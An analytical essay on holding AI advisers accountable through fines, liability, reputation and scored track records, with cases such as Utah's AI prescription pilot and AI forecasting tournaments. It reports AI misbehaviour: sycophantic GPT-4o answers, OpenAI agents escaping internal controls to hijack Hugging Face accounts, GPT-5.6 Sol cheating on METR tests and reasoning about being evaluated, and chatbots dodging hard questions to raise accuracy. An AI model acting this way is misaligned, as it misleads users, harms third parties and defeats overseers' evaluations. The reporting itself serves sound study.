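A small fine may give a lawyer too little reason to check. Suppose that checking a brief takes $300 worth of her time, that an unchecked brief has a 10% chance of containing an invented case, and that filing a brief with an invented case carries a 50% chance of a $5,000 fine. Checking then saves her $250 in fines on average, so the fine alone does not justify it. But she also risks her reputation, which should be more than enough to make checking worthwhile. A lawyer who still does not check has probably underestimated the risk, and a larger fine will not help much if she thinks her software never invents anything.

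Specialised software may encourage that belief. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which AI tools built for legal research gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. One state has responded by requiring court filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist. Training might help too. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a recent case in which the judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course about using AI.

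Sanctions punish the lawyer but don't necessarily compensate anyone who lost money. The fine in *Mata* went to the court. The opposing side may have paid its lawyers to search for nonexistent cases, although some courts make the offender cover that cost. The lawyer's own client may not be harmed. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the fabrications because they were right on the merits.

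### Deloitte's partial refund

Consulting firms also put their names to work done with AI. The Australian government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system it uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the government published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that the team had used an OpenAI model.

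The refund came to a little under A$100,000, so Deloitte kept more than three-quarters of the money. The bad publicity probably hurt it more than the refund did. The government said the report's main findings and recommendations had not changed, which may explain why it did not demand a full refund. But neither Deloitte's reviewers nor the department had caught the errors before publication. If a small company had bought a similar report and kept it private, no outside reader like Rudge would have seen it.

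### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

A doctor who signs off on AI advice also has to consider how a jury would judge her decision. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) gave each of about 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a doctor choosing a dose of a cancer drug. In each story, an AI system recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants then judged whether the doctor had acted reasonably.

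When the AI system recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she had followed it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their judgement of her. Doctors who fear lawsuits therefore have a reason to accept an AI system's advice when it matches normal practice, even if they suspect it is wrong for a particular patient.

In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, about 1,300 American adults read about a patient suing after a radiologist missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

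| What the AI system did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| It missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| It found the problem | 73% | 79% |

Overruling an AI system that turned out to be right made the radiologist look much worse, while agreeing with one that was wrong made little difference. A radiologist who thinks the software has raised a false alarm could therefore protect herself by ordering another scan, a new form of defensive medicine. In the brain bleed case, participants were much more forgiving if they learned how often the software raised false alarms.

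Participants in both experiments read a short scenario alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Few malpractice claims reach a jury, but insurers settle them with juries in mind, and doctors may respond to what they think jurors would do.

### Prescriptions without a doctor's review

Utah is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions without requiring a doctor's approval. Residents have been able to use it since the winter of 2025–26 through Doctronic, a health technology company. A patient proves her identity, photographs an old label or pill bottle and answers questions about her health. The system can renew about 190 medicines for up to 90 days at a time, but it cannot start a new treatment or renew controlled drugs.

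The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases of review for prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews renewals only after the pharmacy receives them. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the 250-patient threshold applies separately to each class of medicine.

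Doctronic charges $4 for a prescription renewal, which would pay for 96 seconds of a doctor's time at $150 an hour. The company could not offer careful individual review at this price for long. Checking a sample is much cheaper and can reveal that the system needs fixing, but at least 90% of patients would get their medicine without a doctor reviewing the decision.

The prescription can still carry a doctor's name, but Utah agreed not to discipline doctors whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber, provided they don't deal directly with the patient. Unlike the operators Elish describes, who take the blame for systems they barely control, these doctors have little to fear from the licensing authorities. Doctronic therefore has to be the one at risk, and the agreement leaves patients free to seek any legal remedy against it.

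Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend its AI prescription programme in April 2026, partly because the board worried about who would be liable. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

The doctor's signature that Utah is removing from some prescription renewals may not have protected patients much. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that doctors often approve renewals from a queue without closely checking recent tests. Utah's pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without asking the prescriber. But the office concedes that missing information matters most for long-term illnesses, which are the ones Doctronic's service covers. For example, a patient on the blood thinner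 apixaban may have started taking ibuprofen since her last appointment. The office proposed that the system ask such patients about bleeding and new painkillers, and pass the case to a doctor if anything had changed.

### What Doctronic's insurance would pay for

Doctronic itself carries the malpractice policy. Becker's reports that the policy holds the AI system to the same standard as a doctor, but does not give its maximum payout or exclusions.

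Doctronic's terms of service could leave the insurer with very little to pay. In May 2026 the state found that the terms said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If a court enforced the cap, a patient who pays $4 for each renewal would get at most $200 for an $80,000 injury. State officials proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the programme.

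It is unclear whether the company made those changes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes an August article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* reporting that the terms still capped damages and required patients to arbitrate individually. The article also noted that the agreement frees Doctronic from the usual duty to keep a medical record and give it to the patient. The company did promise to log each step of the system's decisions, and an injured patient would need that log.

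Even without the cap, a court would have to decide whether Doctronic owes patients the same legal duties as a prescribing doctor. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not settled this, mostly because nobody had brought them the question.

### Results so far

In the first five months of Utah's AI prescribing pilot, the system recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the others. Doctors thought 31% of the cases passed to them could have gone through automatically.

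Doctronic has also publicised a figure of 97%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that this is the share of renewals that either the first or a second doctor found appropriate. Of 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor approved 91, and a second doctor approved about six of the other nine. Because the second doctor reviewed only renewals the first had not approved, this process could raise the figure but could not reveal renewals the first doctor had wrongly approved.

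Both doctors judged the renewals from information that the AI system had gathered. If it had missed that a patient's kidneys were getting worse, both doctors could have agreed with it on a dangerous prescription. The experiments on AI drafts and mammograms also suggest that some doctors agree with the software because it has already given an answer.

Nonalgorithmic cites later figures that Doctronic reported to the state and journalists obtained. From January to September, the service received 2,317 requests, and the AI system completed fewer than 600 of them. Doctors flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns after both reviewers had disagreed with the system. The company says no patient has suffered harm. But even if 600 renewals had caused no injuries, the true injury rate could plausibly be as high as one in 200. For at least the first five months, doctors also approved renewals before they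 went out, so the record provides little evidence of how safe the system is without them.

Utah has since approved other AI health services, including Nolla Health, which began prescribing acne creams in October 2026. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that each prescription carries a clinician's name although no person writes it. This time the company met the medical board before the launch, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. That doctor should have less reason to approve of the software than one the company had picked. But after the first 500 patients, a doctor may check as few as one prescription in ten, and only once a month.

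## The provider's reputation as security for its AI's advice

Even if no court makes an AI company pay for bad advice, the company can lose future business if customers find out that the advice was bad. That future business is its reputational collateral. Doctronic, for example, would presumably lose much of its business if patients learned that its system had renewed a dangerous prescription.

### When a good name is worth protecting

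Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep a seller honest. They assumed that courts enforce no promises, that sellers care only about money, and that a customer who gets a bad product tells everyone. A seller can therefore profit from lowering quality only once, because it then loses all its customers.

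Suppose a careful seller makes a profit of π a year, and cutting corners would earn him an extra G, once. At an interest rate of r, an income of π every year from next year onwards is worth π/r today. He keeps quality up when

π/r > G.

At 5% interest, a seller who makes $10,000 a year has $200,000 to lose, so he stays honest unless he can gain more than that by cheating.

If competition pushes the price down to the cost of careful work, π is zero and cheating is always more profitable. Customers who want quality therefore have to pay more than it costs to produce, and Klein and Leffler compare the extra to "protection money". Customers who understand this will distrust a very low price. Competition pushed prices that low in the laboratory market, and the student sellers undertreated most serious cases.

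In Klein and Leffler's model, sellers compete by spending the extra money on things that lose their value when customers leave, such as advertising and shop signs. An advertisement can reassure customers even if it contains no information about the product, because it shows that the seller has something to lose.

The tax adviser's clients do not all hear about her mistakes. Skipping her $200 check raises the chance of an error by three percentage points. If clients detect one error in five, it raises the chance that a client catches her by 0.03 × 0.2, or 0.6 percentage points. She makes the check only when

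0.006 × V > 200,

where V is the future profit she would lose if a client caught her. So V must exceed about $33,300. If she makes $100 a year from each client, each one is worth $2,000 to her at 5% interest. Losing only the client who catches the error would not be enough to make her check. He would have to take at least 16 others with him.

### eBay sellers and an accounting firm

Reputation can have a large effect when buyers can see what they bought. Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu (2010) studied the histories of sellers on eBay, where buyers post public ratings. A typical seller's weekly sales were growing by 5% before the first negative rating and shrinking by 8% after it. Later negative ratings did much less damage. Sellers also received more negative ratings than usual just before they left the site, perhaps because they no longer had future sales to protect. The bad ratings may also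 have driven some of them out.

The buyer of an audit cannot check it as easily as an eBay buyer can compare a coin with its photograph, and the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows how badly reputation can fail as security in that case. Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, while its worldwide revenue was more than $9 billion a year, so it had good reason not to risk its name for one client. But it approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and its staff shredded documents as an investigation approached. Clients left the firm, and in 2002 it stopped auditing public companies after a conviction that the Supreme Court later overturned.

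Andersen's reputation belonged to the whole firm, but the partner in charge of the Enron audit depended heavily on Enron. The firm had also survived scandals over its audits of Waste Management and Sunbeam, so its partners had some reason to think clients would forgive another. An AI company could create the same conflict of interest if it rewards a product team for attracting users and lets that team decide when a model is safe to release.

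### Noticing a bad answer and going elsewhere

The threat of lost business keeps quality up only if customers notice bad quality, know who supplied it and can buy elsewhere. The seller also needs profits worth protecting and has to expect to stay in business. AI companies meet some of these conditions much better than they meet others.

Klein and Leffler assume that customers learn the quality of a product once they have used it, but users often cannot tell that an answer was bad even after acting on it. Each user also sees only his own conversations, and reputation did little to stop undertreatment in the laboratory market for the same reason.

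Reputation works better as security when one model serves many people, because the same mistake can reach many of them. Suppose a chatbot gives 50,000 people the wrong interval between two vaccines, and only one in 10,000 notices. Five people can complain, and a journalist can check their claim by typing in the same question, which is easier than testing a family doctor. Klein and Leffler add that people are more likely to get useful warnings from friends who buy from the same firm, which favours popular chatbots. But many errors depend on chance or on how the user phrased the question, and nobody else may see them.

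Users may also not know whom to blame, because the pharmacy's chatbot may not say which company trained its model. When buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, they trust the whole industry less, so each firm suffers only a small part of the damage its carelessness does to that trust.

Most people can easily leave a provider, since installing another chatbot takes a minute. Hale (2026) reports in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that Google's Gemini was gaining users by June, although ChatGPT still had more than a billion a month. A business that has built its own software around one model needs longer to switch. The new model may also make the same mistakes as the old one. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that, on one set of questions, when two language models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A user who asks a second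 chatbot to check the first may therefore get false reassurance.

### Profits that lie in the future

OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion between July and September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so it has no current profits to protect. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company expects to use another $40 billion in 2027, but also expects revenue of $105 billion that year. But in Klein and Leffler's model, future profits keep a seller honest, and a growing firm has more of them to lose.

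Investors expected enough of those profits to value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round, so a scandal that lowered this valuation by 1% would cost shareholders $12.5 billion. The safeguard in the earlier example costs $100 million a year and saves the company less than $16 million in damages. It would still pay for itself if it also cut the yearly chance of such a scandal by about 0.7 percentage points. For failures that make the news, reputation could therefore be a much stronger incentive than liability.

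Reputation may be much weaker security against scattered errors. The developer could spend $200,000 on a fix that does as much good in each of 10,000 conversations as the tax adviser's check. The fix would prevent 300 errors, 60 of which users would have noticed. PYMNTS reports that only 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it, so about five of those 60 people might be subscribers. If all five cancel, and each would otherwise have paid $20 a month forever, the company loses future revenue worth about $24,000 at 5% interest. The fix is worth its cost to the company only if the people who notice errors persuade many others to leave.

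A good reputation can also make it more profitable to betray users. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that earns a small fee on the business clients entrust to it, but could take a larger share of it once and start again with a poor reputation. A better reputation brings in more business, which increases both the honest fees and the amount the agent could take. OpenAI could not easily start again under a new name, as an anonymous agent might, but it faces a similar temptation. Advertising in ChatGPT now brings in $3 billion a year, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), and sellers would pay more to influence ChatGPT's recommendations the more users trust them.

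A company about to close has no future profits to protect. Klein and Leffler show that if customers know the date of a seller's last sale, they should expect bad quality on that date. The seller then has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so customers have no reason to trust the seller even now. If nobody knows when the firm will close, the threat of lost business can still deter cheating. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it can plan for years. A start-up with a legal chatbot and six months of cash may care much more about signing up its next thousand users than about its long-term reputation.

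### Bard, GPT-4o and the Pentagon contract

In February 2023, Google published an advertisement in which Bard, its new chatbot, claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. Another telescope had done so in 2004. After Reuters reported the mistake, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day.

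The fall in Google's share price is a poor measure of what one wrong answer costs. Hardly anyone could use Bard yet, and Microsoft had presented a rival search engine with a built-in chatbot the day before. Investors may have worried that Google would lose its search business to Microsoft even without the mistake about the telescope. The shares had more than recovered by the summer.

OpenAI's experience with flattery is more relevant to advice. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model then available to ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users. The model became so agreeable that it praised terrible ideas, and users posted the results online. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The fault was visible to everyone, and the company acted far faster than any court would have.

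But OpenAI had released the update partly because users in a trial seemed to like it, even though some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Public ridicule led the company to correct this extreme case, but milder flattery might have won it customers.

In 2026 many people left ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to its answers. *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts* (Singh, 2026) reports estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower for 28 February, just after OpenAI agreed to let the US military use its models on classified networks. Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as on the previous day. Downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13%, while downloads of Claude rose by 51%. Claude's maker, Anthropic, had refused a similar contract.

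We can't work out from these percentages what share of ChatGPT's users left. If one in 5,000 people normally deleted the app each day, fewer than one in 1,000 did so that Saturday. A boycott had also begun weeks earlier over political donations by OpenAI's president and US immigration authorities' use of its technology, according to The News' *ChatGPT or ‘QuitGPT’?* (2026). Qazinform's *ChatGPT uninstalls jump nearly 300% after OpenAI military deal* reports that another research firm, Similarweb, warned that Claude's rise may have had other causes too. The episode still shows that users can switch quickly when they have a reason they understand. They would find it much harder to notice a slightly higher rate of wrong answers about medicines.

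### After the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had got past OpenAI's internal controls and reached the open internet. *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) reports that the CEO, Clem Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done. He also challenged it to provide $100 million worth of computing to strengthen the defences of Hugging Face's users. OpenAI met him and promised a technical report, which it published in August.

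OpenAI's customers learned more about what its agents had done because outsiders investigated. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe its servers as early as 13 May. OpenAI said it had already disclosed that day's event, but researchers thought the probing went beyond what its report described. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had reported them.

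OpenAI's sales nevertheless grew quickly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that revenue for July to September was nearly 50% higher than in the previous quarter and almost triple that of a year earlier. The number of paying ChatGPT customers rose slightly to about 100 million, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users.

OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a whole year, then stalled at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November. Hindustan Times attributes this largely to a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2. The $70 billion that newspapers reported in September was higher because it counted sales through partners the way Anthropic does, while OpenAI normally counts only its own share of some of them, as Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously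 reported*.

The attack may have cost OpenAI sales even though revenue rose by more than $3 billion from the previous quarter. OpenAI also launched popular models that quarter, cut its prices and sold more agents that automate office work. With revenue growing that much, a $200 million loss in sales would barely have shown in the total. Some business customers may also have been unable to leave before their contracts ended. To isolate the effect, a researcher would need to compare customers who heard about the attack with similar customers who did not.

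The attack also harmed another company, not people who had asked ChatGPT for advice. A user who wanted help with her tax return had no particular reason to think the answers had gotten worse. She might even have taken the attack as proof that OpenAI's models were unusually capable.

OpenAI has given up some business over safety. It cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that safety concerns made it a bad time to go public, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). Concern for its reputation could explain these decisions, but so could fear of lawsuits, new laws or another attack by its own agents.

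## Scored track records in place of stakes

Making advisers suffer for bad advice is only a means of getting clients good advice. The Canadian advisers who put their own savings into expensive funds suffered alongside their clients, but the clients did no better. Someone could have warned the clients by comparing the advisers' past recommendations with a cheap index fund, without penalizing the advisers. By the same reasoning, if an AI system's record shows that it is usually right, a client could trust it even though it has nothing to lose.

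### How to score a forecast

A lawyer who warns of "a real risk" of losing is never wrong, because the warning fits either result. To score her, a client needs her to state a probability. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

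Suppose two lawyers each estimate the chance of winning five claims.

| Claim | Result | Cautious lawyer | Penalty | Bold lawyer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Won | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.00 |
| 2 | Won | 70% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 3 | Lost | 30% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 4 | Won | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 5 | Lost | 60% | 0.36 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Average | | | 0.148 | | 0.206 |

Both lawyers leaned the right way on four claims out of five, but the bold one scores worse because he was certain about a claim that failed. If the client had won that claim, the bold lawyer would have been well ahead, with 0.006 against 0.108, so five claims are far too few to choose a lawyer by.

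The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a lawyer believes the chance of winning is q but says p, she expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She cannot change the last term, and (p − q)² is zero only when she says what she believes. If she believes the probability is 70%, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.25 for saying 90%. A scoring rule is proper if honest forecasts get the best expected score. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between p and o, she would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

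The proof assumes that the adviser cares only about her score. A lawyer who earns $20,000 if the case goes to trial may accept a slightly worse score to get that money.

### Experts, amateurs and play money

Philip Tetlock spent about two decades scoring forecasts by 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. By 2003 he had collected more than 80,000 of their probability estimates. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that on average they did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple statistical rules. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own fields than well-read outsiders. The experts journalists consulted most tended to be more overconfident. These people had reputations to lose, but hardly anyone had been checking their forecasts against what happened.

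Scores can also identify people worth consulting. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later ran forecasting tournaments and called the most accurate participants superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead.

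Economists often argue that forecasts are better when people bet their own money on them. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, tested this on 208 American football games. They compared two websites where people traded contracts that paid 100 if a team won, so a price of 65 implied a 65% chance. Traders on TradeSports used real money, while those on NewsFutures used play money and were given more if they ran out.

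| | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance the price gave the favourite | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| Favourites that won | 65.9% | 66.8% |
| Rank in a contest against 1,947 people | 12th | 11th |

The two sites were about equally accurate. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that real money encourages people to do more research but gives the richest traders the most influence, while traders can get rich in play money only by being right. One of the researchers had co-founded NewsFutures, but anyone could check the prices against the results.

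The play-money traders had some incentive to forecast well, because the richest could bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars. Newspapers also cover football so thoroughly that traders hardly needed to do their own research. Play money might work less well for predicting the sales of an obscure company. Still, the traders forecast well without risking any loss, which is encouraging for advice from an AI system that cannot lose money either.

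### Surgeons who turned patients away

Scoring can also make people behave worse. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass patients, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. Pennsylvania followed in 1992, and both states also published figures for individual surgeons.

A surgeon can lower her death rate by choosing lower-risk patients. Suppose 80 of her 100 patients have a 1% risk of dying after the operation. The other 20 are frail and have a 10% risk with surgery, but a 20% risk without it. If she operates on everyone, she can expect 2.8 deaths. If she turns the frail patients away, her death rate falls from 2.8% to 1%, but expected deaths among the 100 rise to 4.8. The state could remove this temptation by adjusting fully for frailty, but it has only the patients' records, which can miss frailty that the surgeon notices when she examines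 them.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested for this effect using data on elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. After the two states introduced report cards, their bypass patients became healthier than those elsewhere. To see who was harmed, the researchers followed all heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, because hospitals cannot easily choose which emergencies to treat. Among patients who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The evidence on deaths was weaker.

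Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run, although they also helped direct sicker patients to teaching hospitals. Earlier researchers who credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements had counted only patients who received the operation. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

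A chatbot could improve its accuracy in the same way by refusing difficult questions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems, discourages this by ranking the systems on total points instead of average points. In its spring 2026 tournament, one bot's average would have put it in the top five, but it finished 41st because it answered only 51 of the 297 questions.

### Exaggerating to win

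A proper scoring rule can stop rewarding honesty if only the winner gets a prize. The football contest in the play-money experiment gave contestants 100 − 400x² points for each game, where x was the probability they had given to the losing team. Suppose a contestant is 20 points behind the leader with one game left. Both believe the home team has a 70% chance of winning, and the leader reports 70%. If the contestant also reports 70%, they will score the same on that game and the contestant will stay 20 points behind. If the contestant reports 100% instead and the home team wins, the contestant will score 100 points to the leader's 64 and win the contest.

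If she also says 70%, they will earn the same points and she will finish second. If she says 90% and the home team wins, she earns 96 points against the leader's 64 and takes first place. Exaggerating lowers her expected score from 16 points to 0 but raises her chance of winning the contest from 0% to 70%. Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler showed in 2007 that forecasters who want to beat each other should typically exaggerate like this.

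A contest can reduce the temptation to gamble by dividing the prize in proportion to points, as the Metaculus Cup does for its human entrants. But a start-up that wants to advertise a first-place finish still has a reason to gamble.

### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters, at least on the kinds of question used in tournaments. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, uses only questions about the future, so no system can have seen the answers (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

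The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. That result is compatible with equal skill but does not prove it. The superforecasters also made their predictions in 2024, so the Institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

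In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. It also raises the more awkward problem that some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets whose prices the AI systems can see. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. Dominus (2026), in the pseudonymous analysis *The Copier Line*, calculates that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the prices. Copying a good price is sensible, but it won't help a client whose question has no market, such as whether she will win her lawsuit.

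Metaculus compares AI systems with people forecasting at the same time. In spring 2026, a team of the best bots scored −1.25 against a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. A score of zero would mean equal accuracy, and the margin of error ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' lead could have been luck. A year earlier, the bots had scored −20.03. However, nine of the ten professionals still individually outscored every bot. Metaculus (2026) had projected in February that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

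On 5 September 2026 an AI system became the first to win a Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The people it beat may not have been the world's best forecasters, and the contest covered only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches.

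None of these systems had anything to lose, but their developers wanted prizes and customers. The developers could also use scores to improve their bots in a way no human forecaster can match. A developer can give a bot only the information available on a past date, score its forecasts, change its instructions and run it again.

### Whether the score fits the client's question

Most questions in these tests have clear answers within a few months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions with known answers are mostly short-term. Much advice can't be checked against a clear answer. For example, nobody learns what a jury would have awarded a client who settled, so a lawyer's record would cover only clients who went to trial, whose cases may be unusual.

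Clients also tend to ask conditional questions, about what will happen if they do something. A man with a bad knee wants to know how he will be in a year with an operation and without one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found AI much worse at conditional ones. Experts at the Institute expected gradual improvement and thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters on conditional questions. The track record that would help this man most therefore does not yet exist.

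Even a track record on the right kind of question may belong to a different system, because a developer can change a model without changing its name. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 in March and June 2023 whether numbers were prime, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. A deployer can also change a system's advice by rewriting its instructions.

A useful record has to identify the exact version and set-up that produced it. ForecastBench, for example, labels Cassi AI's entry with a date in May 2026. But every new version starts with no record, and ForecastBench adds an entry to its main ranking only after 50 days. A client may have to choose between an old version with a long record and a new one that is probably better, unless the developer has already withdrawn the old one.

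### Leaked answers and broken tests

A score means little if the system has already seen the answers. This is a common problem when researchers test AI forecasters on past events, because the training data or a search result may reveal what happened. For this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026* treats several claims that AI beats superforecasters as inconclusive.

Errors can push a score both up and down, as they did with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies widely used to compare their models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had often failed. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). One test rejected good solutions because it required a specific function name that the instructions never mentioned.

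Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also reproduce the official solution or the exact wording of some problems, which they must have seen in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the replacement's problems were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. By then the top model had scored 80.3%. Since only about 70% of the problems were sound, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken problems had tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass.

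A client who saw an 80% score could not have known any of this. She would have needed someone to audit the test as well as the adviser, much as patients in New York needed someone to check who was missing from the death rates.

### Cheating, and behaviour outside the test

A system can also score well by cheating. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of programming task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The measured task length depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

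| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

An examiner who checked only whether the answers passed would have credited the model with nearly seven weeks of full-time work, instead of about a day and a half. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the amount of cheating in a test may not predict the amount in ordinary use.

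METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation itself. A system that can distinguish a test from real work may behave differently with clients. Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests.

The best protection is to score the work clients actually receive. Utah's plan to have doctors check a sample of AI prescription renewals each month does this, provided the system cannot predict which cases they will choose. Scoring a general chatbot this way would require someone to read private conversations and find out what happened afterwards.

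The scorekeeper also needs to be independent. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report before publication because the evaluation used confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Compensation and rare disasters

Even an honest, well-audited track record does not compensate anyone for the adviser's errors. The patient who took ibuprofen with warfarin has still lost $80,000, even if the chatbot is right 99.8% of the time.

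A track record is also weak evidence about very rare failures. If a system gives n answers without a disaster, the true disaster rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, because a system with that rate would have about a 5% chance of producing no disasters in n answers. To show that fewer than one health answer in a million kills someone, a tester would need about three million answers without a death, and would have to find out what happened after each one.

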